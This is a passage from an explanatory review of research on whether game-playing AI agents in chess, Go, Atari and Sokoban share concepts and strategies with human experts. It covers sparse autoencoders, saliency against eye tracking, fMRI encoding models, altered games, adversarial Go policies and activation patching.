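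Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, also compared activations from good and inferior lines, using Leela Chess Zero instead of AlphaZero. A *sparse autoencoder* splits activations into features much as a transcoder does, but tries to reconstruct the activation vector it was given. Poupart's version receives the activations for the starting position together with those for a later position, which comes from either a good or an inferior line. It divides the features into a common part **c** and a differentiating part **d**, and training includes the loss

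‖**c**⁺ − **c**⁻‖₁ + ‖**d**⁺ ⊙ **d**⁻‖₁

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first term is zero if the common features are identical for both lines, and the second is zero if no differentiating feature is active in both. The method can therefore learn many features from many positions at once, whereas Schut and colleagues solved a separate problem for each concept.

The separation worked only weakly. A linear probe used to predict from the features whether a position came from a good line reached an F1 score of 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.537 with the common ones. Random guessing would score 0.5 if both kinds of line were equally frequent. Poupart writes that the common features did better, which contradicts these figures.

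Poupart interpreted hand-picked features by looking at the positions that activated them most. One feature, for example, seemed to respond to threats by rooks. No chess players tried to learn from the features, so it is unclear whether doing so would help anyone play better.

### Motifs without activations

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, look for ideas people can read immediately. Their method, BinProp, uses a language model to write short programs that each check a position for one motif, such as a passed pawn. It works from positions and from lines of play calculated by Stockfish, and does not inspect the activations of any chess network. Press and Golubev state that they do not test whether the motifs reproduce the engine's internal reasoning.

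BinProp tests each program on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. "The player to move is ahead in material" was true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. The method keeps motifs with a gap of more than one percentage point and removes those that largely duplicate a better one. To explain a move, it picks motifs with a large gap that appear after that move but not after a weaker alternative.

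An explanation can fit the examples without being useful for understanding chess. For example, a language model proposed the motif that Black had a pawn on d6, which happened to be true after the better move and false after the weaker one. Press and Golubev therefore also tested motifs on positions where the better move had been played but the advantage was later lost. They calculated accuracy separately for these positions, positions that kept the advantage and positions after the weaker move, and used the lowest of the three as the score. Asking Anthropic's language model Fable 5 directly gave an average score of 3.1%, while using BinProp with the same model gave 29.6%.

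Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses, but the 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 70.9% includes 50%, so the preference is uncertain. Most of the language models' lists included having more material and having the bishop pair, both familiar ideas. Some motifs were less familiar, including one for pieces tied to passive defence. The motif programs might also help with Schut and colleagues' puzzles, because running them on the prototypes of one concept could reveal a property that the puzzles share.

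### Go professionals before and after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have studied with strong programs for years, without the limits of a short experiment. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in professional games between 1980 and 2026. They measured *strategic tension*, which is how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on each other. They used the Go program KataGo to estimate who would end up controlling each point, but did not examine its activations.

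The researchers treat groups of stones and contested areas as nodes in a network. They place a stone on a random empty point and see how KataGo's estimates change. If the estimates for two nodes repeatedly shift in a related way, the link between them is strong, though distance weakens it. The network's tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths. Two nodes joined by a link of 0.5 have a tension of 0.5, while three nodes all joined to each other by links of 0.5 have a tension of 1.

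Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose faster after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then remained high. Games since 2016 came close to those of Leela Zero, an open-source program that learned from self-play. The rise began before AlphaGo's victory in 2016, so AlphaGo cannot have started it. Cerioli and colleagues point out that earlier programs based on Monte Carlo tree search were improving around 2008. However, the game records aren't enough to separate the influence of these programs from other changes in professional Go.

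Random moves produced the highest tension for most of the game, and among human players tension fell as skill increased, so greater tension does not necessarily mean better or more machine-like play. A mixed group of tournament programs played farther from the previous move and closer to the edge, but since 2016 professionals have shifted slightly in the opposite direction on both measures. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked AI to better and more novel moves, but also to play that relies on fewer patterns. A professional who copies a program's opening would contribute to such changes without necessarily understanding why the program plays it.

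## Comparisons with human gaze and brain activity

Game records show what a person did, but not what they looked at or how their brain responded to the screen. Researchers can measure gaze with eye trackers and brain activity with scanners, then compare these measurements with an agent's activations. The comparison of AlphaZero with grandmaster games used neither kind of measurement.

### Saliency maps and gaze in six Atari games

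Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared agents trained with PPO with human experts in Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Montezuma's Revenge, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. For the agent, they computed a saliency map by blurring the screen around one pixel at a time and measuring how much the network's output changed:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

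Here I is the original image, Φ(I, i, j) is the image blurred around pixel (i, j), and π_u is the list of numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. If blurring the ball changes this list from (2, 0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1.5, 0.5), the score at that pixel is ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1. The researchers computed this score for every fifth pixel in each direction and rescaled the resulting map to add up to 1.

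The human data came from Atari-HEAD, a collection of eye-tracking recordings. Players' eye movements were hurried and inaccurate at the usual 60 frames a second, so the game advanced almost frame by frame to give them time to look and decide. They scored about 35 times as high as the human players in earlier reinforcement learning studies. They were experts by score, but they played under much easier conditions than the professional games tester in the DQN study.

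Agents make mistakes that experts avoid, so the expert recordings contain few of the situations in which agents get into trouble. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to predict where an expert would look, given four successive screens. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with real gaze on complete recordings held out of training, compared with 0 for random predictions. Most of the study's results compare the agent with this predicted gaze.

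The researchers sampled 100 screens per game from a trained agent's play and compared the two maps by their correlation across pixels. This measure penalises an agent equally for neglecting what a person looks at and for responding to something else. But people can keep track of an object without looking at it, so the researchers also used the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ Q log(Q / P)

where Q is the human map, P is the agent's map and the sum runs over all pixels. (They added a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose a person's gaze is 80% on the ball and 20% on the paddle. An agent with 40% of its saliency on the ball, 10% on the paddle and 50% on the bricks has a divergence of 0.69. If it has 1% on the ball, 49% on the paddle and 50% on the bricks, the divergence is 3.33. The measure thus penalises neglect heavily. It also penalises extra attention a little, contrary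 to the researchers' intention, because saliency on the bricks leaves less for the ball and the paddle.

### Gaze similarity, training and score

The agents' maps correlated with predicted human gaze at 0.17 on average before training and 0.32 after. Early in training, the maps were more similar to a model of eye-catching colours, edges and brightness. Later they focused on objects linked to reward, such as the chicken the player steers across the road in Freeway. Maps from five training runs of the same agent correlated with one another at 0.92, so the agents remained far more like each other than like the experts. We could judge how human-like a correlation of 0.32 is by comparing it with the correlation between two experts.

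As the agents' maps became more like human gaze, their scores also rose. Across ten saved versions of the agent, the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.81 in the five games where the agent scored at all. Anything that improves steadily during training will correlate with score. However, the correlation was only 0.40 when Guo and colleagues replaced human gaze with a map of on-screen movement, which suggests that part of the correlation is specific to gaze.

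Fully trained agents that learned by different methods provide a better test. The researchers examined six other algorithms, including DQN and A2C, and found that the correlation between gaze similarity and score averaged 0.63. It ranged from 0.30 in Frostbite, which could be due to chance, to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. Here they cut the score display out of the maps because networks that estimate action values respond to it. This is standard practice, but it may also remove a real difference between the agents and human gaze.

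Similarity also depended on the discount factor γ, which weights later points, and was highest at γ = 0.9. In Seaquest, agents with γ = 0.99 or higher responded to the oxygen bar even when an enemy was approaching. With γ = 0.9, the agent concentrated on the enemy, as the gaze model did, and scored 15% more than with γ = 0.99. But a person can glance at the oxygen bar, remember the level and look elsewhere, so gaze may understate how much the oxygen matters to the person's plan.

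The need to test attention and strategy separately is clearest on the screens just before an agent lost a life. On these screens in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's maps resembled human gaze less than usual, and in one example the agent neglected an approaching enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agent's maps resembled human gaze more than usual. In one Seaquest example, both the agent's map and the human gaze map highlighted the empty oxygen bar, but the agent did not surface for air.

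### What saliency maps can explain

Guo and colleagues cite an objection by Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen, who called saliency maps "exploratory" rather than explanatory. Researchers can use a map to form a hypothesis about why an agent acted as it did, but to test it they have to change the game state and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected.

This objection applies to the explanations people attach to the maps, such as the claim that an agent lost a life because it failed to notice an enemy. Blurring changes pixels and can produce images that never occur in the game, whereas a claim about noticing enemies concerns what happens when an enemy is present, absent or somewhere else. The objection does not invalidate the measured correlations, since blurring the ball did change the network's output.

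A region can have a high saliency score without affecting the agent's choice. If blurring it adds 1 to each of three output numbers, the saliency score is 1.5, but the action probabilities don't change. The human map has a different limitation, because eye tracking shows where someone looks but not whether what they see there affects their next move.

### Predicting brain activity from DQN

Brain scans can also detect processing of things that a player is not looking at. Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, scanned six people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). It measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow nerve activity by several seconds, in small cubes of brain tissue called *voxels*. Each participant played Pong, the driving game Enduro and Space Invaders for 1.5 hours each.

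The researchers trained a DQN for each game without any human data and then passed the participants' screens through it. To relate its activations to the scans, they used an *encoding model*, which predicts the activity of each voxel from features of what the person saw. They reduced each of DQN's four hidden layers to 100 numbers with PCA, averaged these 400 features over each second and fitted

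ŷ(t) = Σₖ [aₖ fₖ(t − 5) + bₖ fₖ(t − 6)]

Here ŷ(t) is the predicted activity of one voxel at second t, and fₖ is the k-th feature. The model uses the features from five and six seconds earlier because the blood response is delayed. The researchers fitted the weights aₖ and bₖ by ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights, λ Σ (aₖ² + bₖ²). They then predicted activity in runs not used for fitting and correlated the predictions with the measurements.

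An encoding model is in effect a probe that predicts a voxel's activity instead of a chess concept, so it also needs baselines. Cross and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to four alternatives:

- the participant's left-hand and right-hand button presses
- principal components of the raw pixels
- a DQN trained on one of the other games
- a variational autoencoder trained on the screens alone, without rewards or actions

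In all but one participant, the DQN trained on the game being played predicted brain activity better than all four alternatives, so finger movements or simple visual features alone probably don't explain the result. When the researchers combined the DQN, the pixel components and the autoencoder in one model, each explained some activity that the others did not, so the DQN's features missed part of how the brain processed the screen.

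### Brain regions and the features they share with DQN

The predictions were most accurate along the dorsal visual stream, which runs from the visual cortex at the back of the head to the parietal lobe and is used to turn visual information into movement. They were less accurate in the ventral stream, which runs to the temporal lobe and is used mainly to recognise objects. DQN's features also predicted activity in motor and premotor areas, which control and prepare movements.

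In Pong, Cross and colleagues identified much of what the network and the brain had in common. They recorded the ball's position and velocity and the positions of both paddles in every frame, then used a representational similarity measure to compare these features with DQN's layers and with brain activity. The last two hidden layers resembled the features more closely (correlations of 0.53 and 0.55) than the raw pixels did (0.06). Activity in visual, parietal and motor areas also reflected the features in all six participants.

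The Enduro results gave evidence of more abstract processing. Snow, fog and nightfall change how the screen looks during a race, but the right way to steer past a car stays much the same. The researchers fitted a separate encoding model to each of the 64 filters in DQN's third layer. Filters that were less sensitive to weather and time of day were relatively better at predicting activity in parietal areas than in early visual areas. The parietal cortex therefore seems to discard some visual differences that don't matter for driving.

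A linear classifier using the hidden layers of the same DQN predicted which of two directions a participant chose in 84% of cases in Enduro, 75% in Pong and 68% in Space Invaders, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures exclude frames in which the participant did not steer. Participants took no action far more often than DQN would have on the same screens, which the researchers attributed to the effort of pressing buttons and limits on how fast people can switch actions.

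### The skill of the participants

Cross and colleagues recruited people from Caltech and Pasadena and gave them five minutes of practice on each game before the first scan. According to their supplement, the six participants' average scores in Space Invaders ranged from 664 to 1,399 points, while the professional tester in the DQN study scored 1,652. The participants also scored below the tester in Pong and Enduro, but the eight-minute runs cut some of those games short.

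The newly trained DQN scored only 910 points in Space Invaders. Three of the six participants scored higher, and the DQN published in 2015 scored 1,976. The study compares ordinary players with an agent of roughly similar strength in that game, so it does not show whether an expert's brain activity would resemble DQN's activations more closely or less closely.

### Do stronger agents predict brain activity better?

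*Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2026) repeated the approach with three agents of different strength. The 23 participants were not selected for gaming experience, and each practised a game for 35 minutes before playing it in the scanner. The table shows average scores.

| Game | DQN | Ape-X | SEED | Participants | Professional tester |
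|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 43 | 470 | 768 | 70 | 32 |
| Space Invaders | 761 | 2,571 | 3,627 | 1,347 | 1,652 |
| Enduro | 373 | 500 | 500 | 313 | 310 |

The participants' lead over the tester in Breakout is misleading because the researchers slowed the paddle to make it easier to control. In Enduro, 500 was the highest possible score.

SEED, the strongest agent, predicted brain activity best in every region that the researchers compared. But Ape-X predicted it hardly better than DQN did, even though Ape-X scored eleven times as many points in Breakout and more than three times as many in Space Invaders.

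SEED's advantage may come from its memory. DQN and Ape-X receive only the last four frames, while SEED also has an LSTM, a network component that keeps information from earlier in the game. The three agents' first layers predicted brain activity about equally well, and most of SEED's lead came from the layer after the LSTM. The lead was also larger in parietal and premotor areas than in early visual areas.

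However, SEED had trained on about 40 billion frames, compared with 800 million for Ape-X and 60 million for DQN, and it had more units. Haberland and colleagues trained DQN and Ape-X until their scores stopped improving, so they think the amount of training mattered little, but they acknowledge that it could have contributed. Training a copy of SEED without the LSTM on the same number of frames would separate the effect of the LSTM from that of the amount of training.

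The order of SEED's layers also roughly matched the order of processing in the brain. Early layers were the best predictors for a larger share of voxels in early visual areas, and later layers for a larger share in parietal, premotor and prefrontal areas. Cross and colleagues had found no such clear order with DQN.

Haberland and colleagues found no relation between a participant's score and how well the encoding models predicted that person's brain activity from the agents' features. If the agents had learned what distinguishes skilled players, one might expect better predictions for the best participants, but this is a weak test because the participants were not selected for expertise. The researchers also cite earlier work in which networks trained by reinforcement learning predicted brain activity during video games better than networks trained to imitate human play.

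### Why prediction does not establish a shared strategy

An encoding model can succeed just because the person and the network process the same screen. Suppose one Space Invaders player clears the columns from left to right and another always shoots the nearest invader. Both have to keep track of the invaders, the missiles and their own ship. A network that represents these objects could predict brain activity in both players, even if its policy matched neither strategy.

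The model also omits what the network does with its features. A DQN with its output layer reversed, so that it always picks the worst-rated action, would predict Cross and colleagues' scans exactly as well as the original. Haberland and colleagues likewise caution that a network can predict accurately without capturing the brain's mechanisms.

In the 2021 preprint *Validating the Representational Space of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models of Behavior*, Bruch, McClure and colleagues propose a stricter series of tests. They first test whether two sets of representations have a similar geometry, meaning that situations far apart in one are also far apart in the other. They then test whether common underlying factors produce this similarity, and whether those factors carry the same information about what to do.

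A player's brain and an agent's network can have similar geometry and still differ in important ways. Suppose both separate safe from dangerous situations by a distance of 10, but the brain also separates two plans by a distance of 1, while the network separates two background colours by 1. Their distances will largely agree because the separation between safe and dangerous is so much larger, even though the network does not represent the plans at all.

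Bruch and colleagues found a similar problem in data from rats. The rats smelled a sequence of odours and decided after each odour whether to visit a well that might contain sugar water. At two points in the sequence, the same odour could mean reward or no reward, depending on which odours had come before. They compared recordings from the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, with two agents, only one of which had recurrent memory. The agent without recurrent memory matched much of the overall geometry of the recordings but misplaced those two points.

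The researchers used *canonical correlation analysis* to find common factors, which are weighted sums of the features in each set that correlate as strongly as possible. They trained a classifier to predict the correct choice from the agent's factors and tested it on those from the rats' neurons. With the agent that had a memory, the classifier became more accurate as the rats learned the task. This is stronger evidence than an encoding model gives, because the agent's factors must carry information about the choice in a form that also lets the classifier predict it from the rats' neurons.

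Even then, the rat and the agent may arrive at the right choice for different reasons. In a comparable test in Seaquest, researchers could train a classifier on an agent's activations to distinguish collecting divers for the bonus from surfacing only for air. If the classifier also worked on an expert's brain activity, including on screens where both plans begin with the same movement, that would be evidence about strategy that neither gaze nor an ordinary encoding model can provide.

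## Changing the game or the network to test a claimed strategy

Researchers can test whether an agent and an expert share a strategy by changing a condition the strategy depends on. If they share it, they should respond alike. For example, a player who waits in the opponents' base because the flag will reappear there should leave if the flag starts reappearing somewhere else, while a player who stands there out of habit will stay, even if their play looked identical before.

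Researchers can also change an agent's network while it plays. If some feature of the activations encodes the claimed strategy, altering that feature should change play in the way the strategy implies. Nobody can edit a human expert's activations in the same way, so researchers can use this test to explain the agent's behaviour but not to compare it with a person's.

### Simplified Atari games

Blüml and colleagues could not rewrite the Atari games because their source code is proprietary, so they changed values in the console's memory during play. In Pong, they overwrote the opponent's vertical position with its previous value whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. This kept the opponent still until the agent returned the ball, which should not make the game harder.

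The comparison with people used 15 games, with one variation of each, and players recruited online without selection for skill. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original version for another 15 and the variation for 15. The analysis covers 128 people. The agents had trained only on the original games. The table gives scores for eight of the games before and after the change. IMPALA is an algorithm designed to train on many machines at once, and here it also used a more complex network than DQN.

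| Game | Change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Cars stand still | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes stand still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 |
| Pong | Opponent often stands still | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
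| Space Invaders | Shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |

People's scores rose in six of the other seven games and fell slightly in Bank Heist. IMPALA was the most robust of the agents that learn from pixels, but it still lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

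Seaquest gives the clearest evidence about a strategy. With no enemies to shoot, a player has to earn points by rescuing divers, which Zahavy and colleagues found DQN had not learned to do. People scored more than four times as much in this version, while DQN lost almost all of its score. C51, a relative of DQN, had averaged over 120,000 points in the original game and scored nothing in this one. Similarly, the player in Kangaroo is supposed to bring a mother kangaroo to her joey, but the agents had learned to go after the enemies instead and scored next to nothing once the enemies were gone.

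In Pong, the agents had learned a shortcut. The built-in opponent follows the ball up and down, so an agent can work out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. When the opponent stopped moving, DQN went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15. The problem had not been visible in saliency maps, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that watches the ball.

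When the shields in Space Invaders were moved by three pixels, people scored slightly more, but DQN lost nearly 90% of its points. Overlapping clusters on a map of human and DQN states from the original game could not have shown that DQN's play depended on the exact position of the shields.

A lower score does not always refute a claim about strategy, though. Every sensible strategy in Breakout still works when the paddle and ball are turned red, so DQN's collapse there probably means its network no longer recognised the objects. An empty sea in Seaquest is also an unfamiliar picture, which could itself lower the score. To test the strategy, a researcher needs a control that changes the screen about as much but keeps the condition the strategy depends on.

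The size of a drop depends on how well the player did before. Blüml and colleagues measure it by

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

where M is the player's score in the original game, R is the score of random play, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the variation. For Ms. Pac-Man, this gives −37% for people and −90% for DQN. Yet in the new maze both scored between 600 and 700 points. DQN had more to lose because it had been four times as good in the old one.

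The human data also slightly favour people, because everyone played the variation last, after half an hour with the game, and the sample instruction page for Freeway told players that the cars would be stopped. The players were not experts: they lost at Pong by an average of 15 points, while the professional score that Blüml and colleagues cite is a win by nearly 15. The study shows that ordinary players adapt easily to these changes, but an expert with habits fitted to the original game might find it harder. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people may have learned routes in Ms. Pac-Man that did not carry over to the new maze, although tiredness could also explain the drop.

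### Unusual opponents in Go

In Go, researchers can create unfamiliar situations without changing the rules, by training an opponent to look for them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced the best-known example, the *cyclic attack*. The attacker gets the program to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then captures the ring because the program fails to detect the danger in time. One of the paper's authors, an expert Go player, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs with it, without computer help.

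The original attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. It won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 search steps per move, although its play was otherwise weak. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against such attacks.

KataGo's developers had already tried one of these defenses, starting a small share of its training games from positions with cyclic groups. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. However, when Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further, it learned a variant with a larger ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. It led KataGo to give up two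 stones as if it could then take one back, although the rule against repeating a board position forbade the recapture. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, well above the 64 at which the researchers consider it superhuman.

The researchers then trained an attacker and a defender against each other in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps. More search made the defender harder to beat, so the training gave some protection. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer. The transformer played at a professional level but also lost to cyclic attacks. The researchers suspect that self-play causes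 the weakness, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to judge a cyclic group correctly.

These games limit what one can conclude when a program seems to share a concept with people. In ordinary games, KataGo evaluates the safety of groups of stones very accurately, and a probe for "safe group" fitted to such games could score very highly. But KataGo fails on groups that don't normally occur, such as rings. Human players apply the concept to rings as well, and Tseng and colleagues report that even novices can easily learn to defend against the attack. A high probe score on ordinary games is therefore evidence only that the program agrees with people on ordinary positions.

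The comparison is not entirely fair to the programs, because no one can make a professional play thousands of games without learning while an opponent searches for weaknesses. People tested that way might also turn out to have exploitable blind spots. But this objection applies less to the cyclic attack than to attacks in general, because people can understand this weakness and avoid it. In that respect it differs from the preferred routes that the two games testers exploited in Capture the Flag, which were habits rather than misjudgements.

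### Activation patching and look-ahead in Leela

*Activation patching* measures how much a part of a network contributes to its output. A researcher runs the network on an original position and a slightly altered one, then repeats the original run with a few activations copied from the altered run. If the output changes a lot, the replaced activations must have held information about the original position that the output depended on.

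Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used the method on Leela Chess Zero. They left out the tree search, so any look-ahead they found had to happen inside the network. Leela's network is a transformer with a separate activation vector for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can replace the information on one square at a time.

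In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, although no piece goes to h4 until two moves later (counting both players' moves). The researchers tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version does not. They chose alterations to the positions, such as adding or removing one piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker version's, so that the alterations would not merely disturb simple rules of thumb.

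The effect of a patch is the drop in the log odds of the correct move,

log[p / (1 − p)] − log[p* / (1 − p*)]

where p is the move's probability before the patch and p* its probability afterwards. Patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88 in layer 10. That is enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the squares with no obvious role in the puzzle averaged only 0.55.

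The researchers also found a connection that carries this information back to the current move. Each attention layer has 24 heads, and each head has one number for every pair of squares. In one head in layer 12, zeroing the number that links the third move's square to the first move's square reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 numbers in that head had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy on Leela, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised copy. The follow-up study *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examined the same version of Leela.

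Removing the information changes the move, which is much stronger evidence than a probe alone could give. But it supports a narrower claim than "Leela thinks ahead like a player." Jenner and colleagues looked at difficult puzzles with one best line, many of them involving sacrifices, and did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a grandmaster does when choosing between two plans.

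### Correct moves that Leela rejects

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's network can look ahead correctly and still choose another move. They silenced all layers after a given one and passed the activations straight to the part of the network that outputs moves. This shows which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the end. Nearly a quarter of these were checkmates in two moves.

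When the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead seemed to be working as usual. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% Leela instead chose a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture. The researchers therefore suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the result of the look-ahead.

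To measure such preferences, they used Stockfish's scores for concepts such as king safety and calculated

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)]

Here π(m) is the probability a layer's policy assigns to move m, and c(s) and c(s′) are the concept's scores before and after the move. If a layer assigns a 60% probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 40% to one that worsens it by 20, the result is −2. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, and later layers put increasing weight on the player's own safety.

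The researchers then shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved. Random shifts did much worse, which supports the explanation. However, shifts based on some other concepts also helped, and the researchers cannot say how the network implements the preference.

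The preference for safety also has benefits. When Sandmann and colleagues ran a tournament between policies read from different layers, the complete network reached a rating of 2,268, while the policy from the second-to-last layer reached 1,670. The last layer makes Leela a far better player, even though it rejects some brilliant sacrifices that earlier layers found. With enough tree search, the full program finds those moves again.

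Look-ahead can be present in a network without determining its moves, like the divers that DQN encoded in Seaquest. People also sometimes see a sacrifice and decline it, so rejecting a correct move doesn't by itself distinguish the network from a human player. A real comparison would give the forgotten puzzles to strong players, record the lines they considered, and check whether they found the sacrifice before rejecting it.

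### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The agent has no built-in model of what its moves will do, but its network has a memory and runs three rounds of calculation before each move.

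The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square of the grid, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". When drawn as arrows, these predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and some changed when the initial route would not have worked. Making the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave its network 15 more rounds of calculation, also made the routes more accurate.

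To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally takes the short one. They then changed the activation vector g of selected squares to

g′ = g + **w**

where **w** is the probe's weight vector for an answer such as "never" or "down". They added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

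| Intervention in the last layer | Probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent should walk the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent should push a box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the first layer, changing the box's route worked in only 56.2% of levels, compared with 31.5% for random vectors. The arrows usually changed along with the behaviour, which suggests that the agent formed a new plan and was not just pushed step by step. This is probably the most complete case so far of reading an agent's plan, altering it and getting the predicted behaviour.

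The Sokoban study has no human data, so it does not show that people plan levels in the same way. The agent's two directions of search suggest a test. If people also work backwards from the targets, covering a target for the first few seconds should delay their planning more than covering an empty square. Researchers could cover the same squares in the agent's input.

### A combined test for tunnelling in Breakout

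A map, a change to the game and a change to the network can all test the same claim about a strategy. One such claim is that DQN, like human experts, digs tunnels in Breakout to get the ball behind the wall. The experts could be 20 people who each beat the professional tester's average of 32 points and dig a tunnel in at least half of their ordinary games. Comparing five separately trained DQNs would show how much the agents differ from one another.

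Researchers use the map to locate the strategy. They pass ordinary games played by experts and agents through one DQN, draw the map and have experienced players name the groups without knowing who was playing. The researchers then use the original activation vectors to check whether experts and agents go through the same phases in the same order: digging, sending the ball through the gap and keeping it above the wall.

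For the change to the game, the researchers prepare pairs of positions with the same ball, paddle and score and the same number of missing bricks on the right. In one position, the missing bricks form an open column. In the other, they are scattered and the wall is still closed. A player who wants to get the ball behind the wall should aim for the open column and not start a new tunnel on the left. The response is

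E = share of shots to the right with an open column − share with scattered gaps

Suppose the experts aim right 70% of the time with an open column and 30% with scattered gaps, while the agents do so 34% and 30% of the time. E is then 40 percentage points for the experts and 4 for the agents. Recording where the ball goes instead of how the paddle moves reduces the influence of reflexes. The researchers should also run the test in mirror image, because Zahavy and colleagues' agent dug on the left and may recognise tunnels only there. As in Jenner and colleagues' study, they can choose pairs that barely affect a weaker network, such as a DQN saved before it learned to tunnel. Only each person's first few attempts should count, because people learn during the experiment and the trained networks do not.

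For the change to the network, a probe supplies a direction **u** of length 1 that stands for "open column on the right". In positions with scattered gaps, the researchers replace the last hidden layer's activations **h** at every step with

**h**′ = **h** + (b − **h**·**u**)**u**

where b is the average of **h**·**u** when there really is an open column. If **h**·**u** is 0.2 and b is 1.0, they add 0.8**u**. Copying the whole layer from the other position would prove nothing, because DQN's action values depend only on that layer and would necessarily match those of the other position. With the single direction changed, the agent should aim right even though the wall is closed. Random directions with changes of the same size serve as a control, and the agent should still return the ball about as often as before.

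| Test | Result that supports a match | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Agents and experts share phases and their order about as closely as two experts do | Experts' digging falls in groups the agents rarely enter, or the order differs clearly |
| Changed game | The agents' E lies within the range of individual experts, on both sides | E is near zero, or the agents respond only to tunnels on the left |
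| Changed network | The tunnel direction makes the agent aim right, and random directions do not | A feature unrelated to tunnels, such as the score display, accounts for the whole response |

The researchers should fix these criteria before they collect the data. A tunnel direction that has no effect would not by itself count against a match, since the probe may have found a direction the network does not use. If the map shows close overlap but the agents ignore the open column, the result from the changed game should count for more, because in ordinary games a habit of hitting the ball to the left can produce the same states as an intention to get behind the wall.
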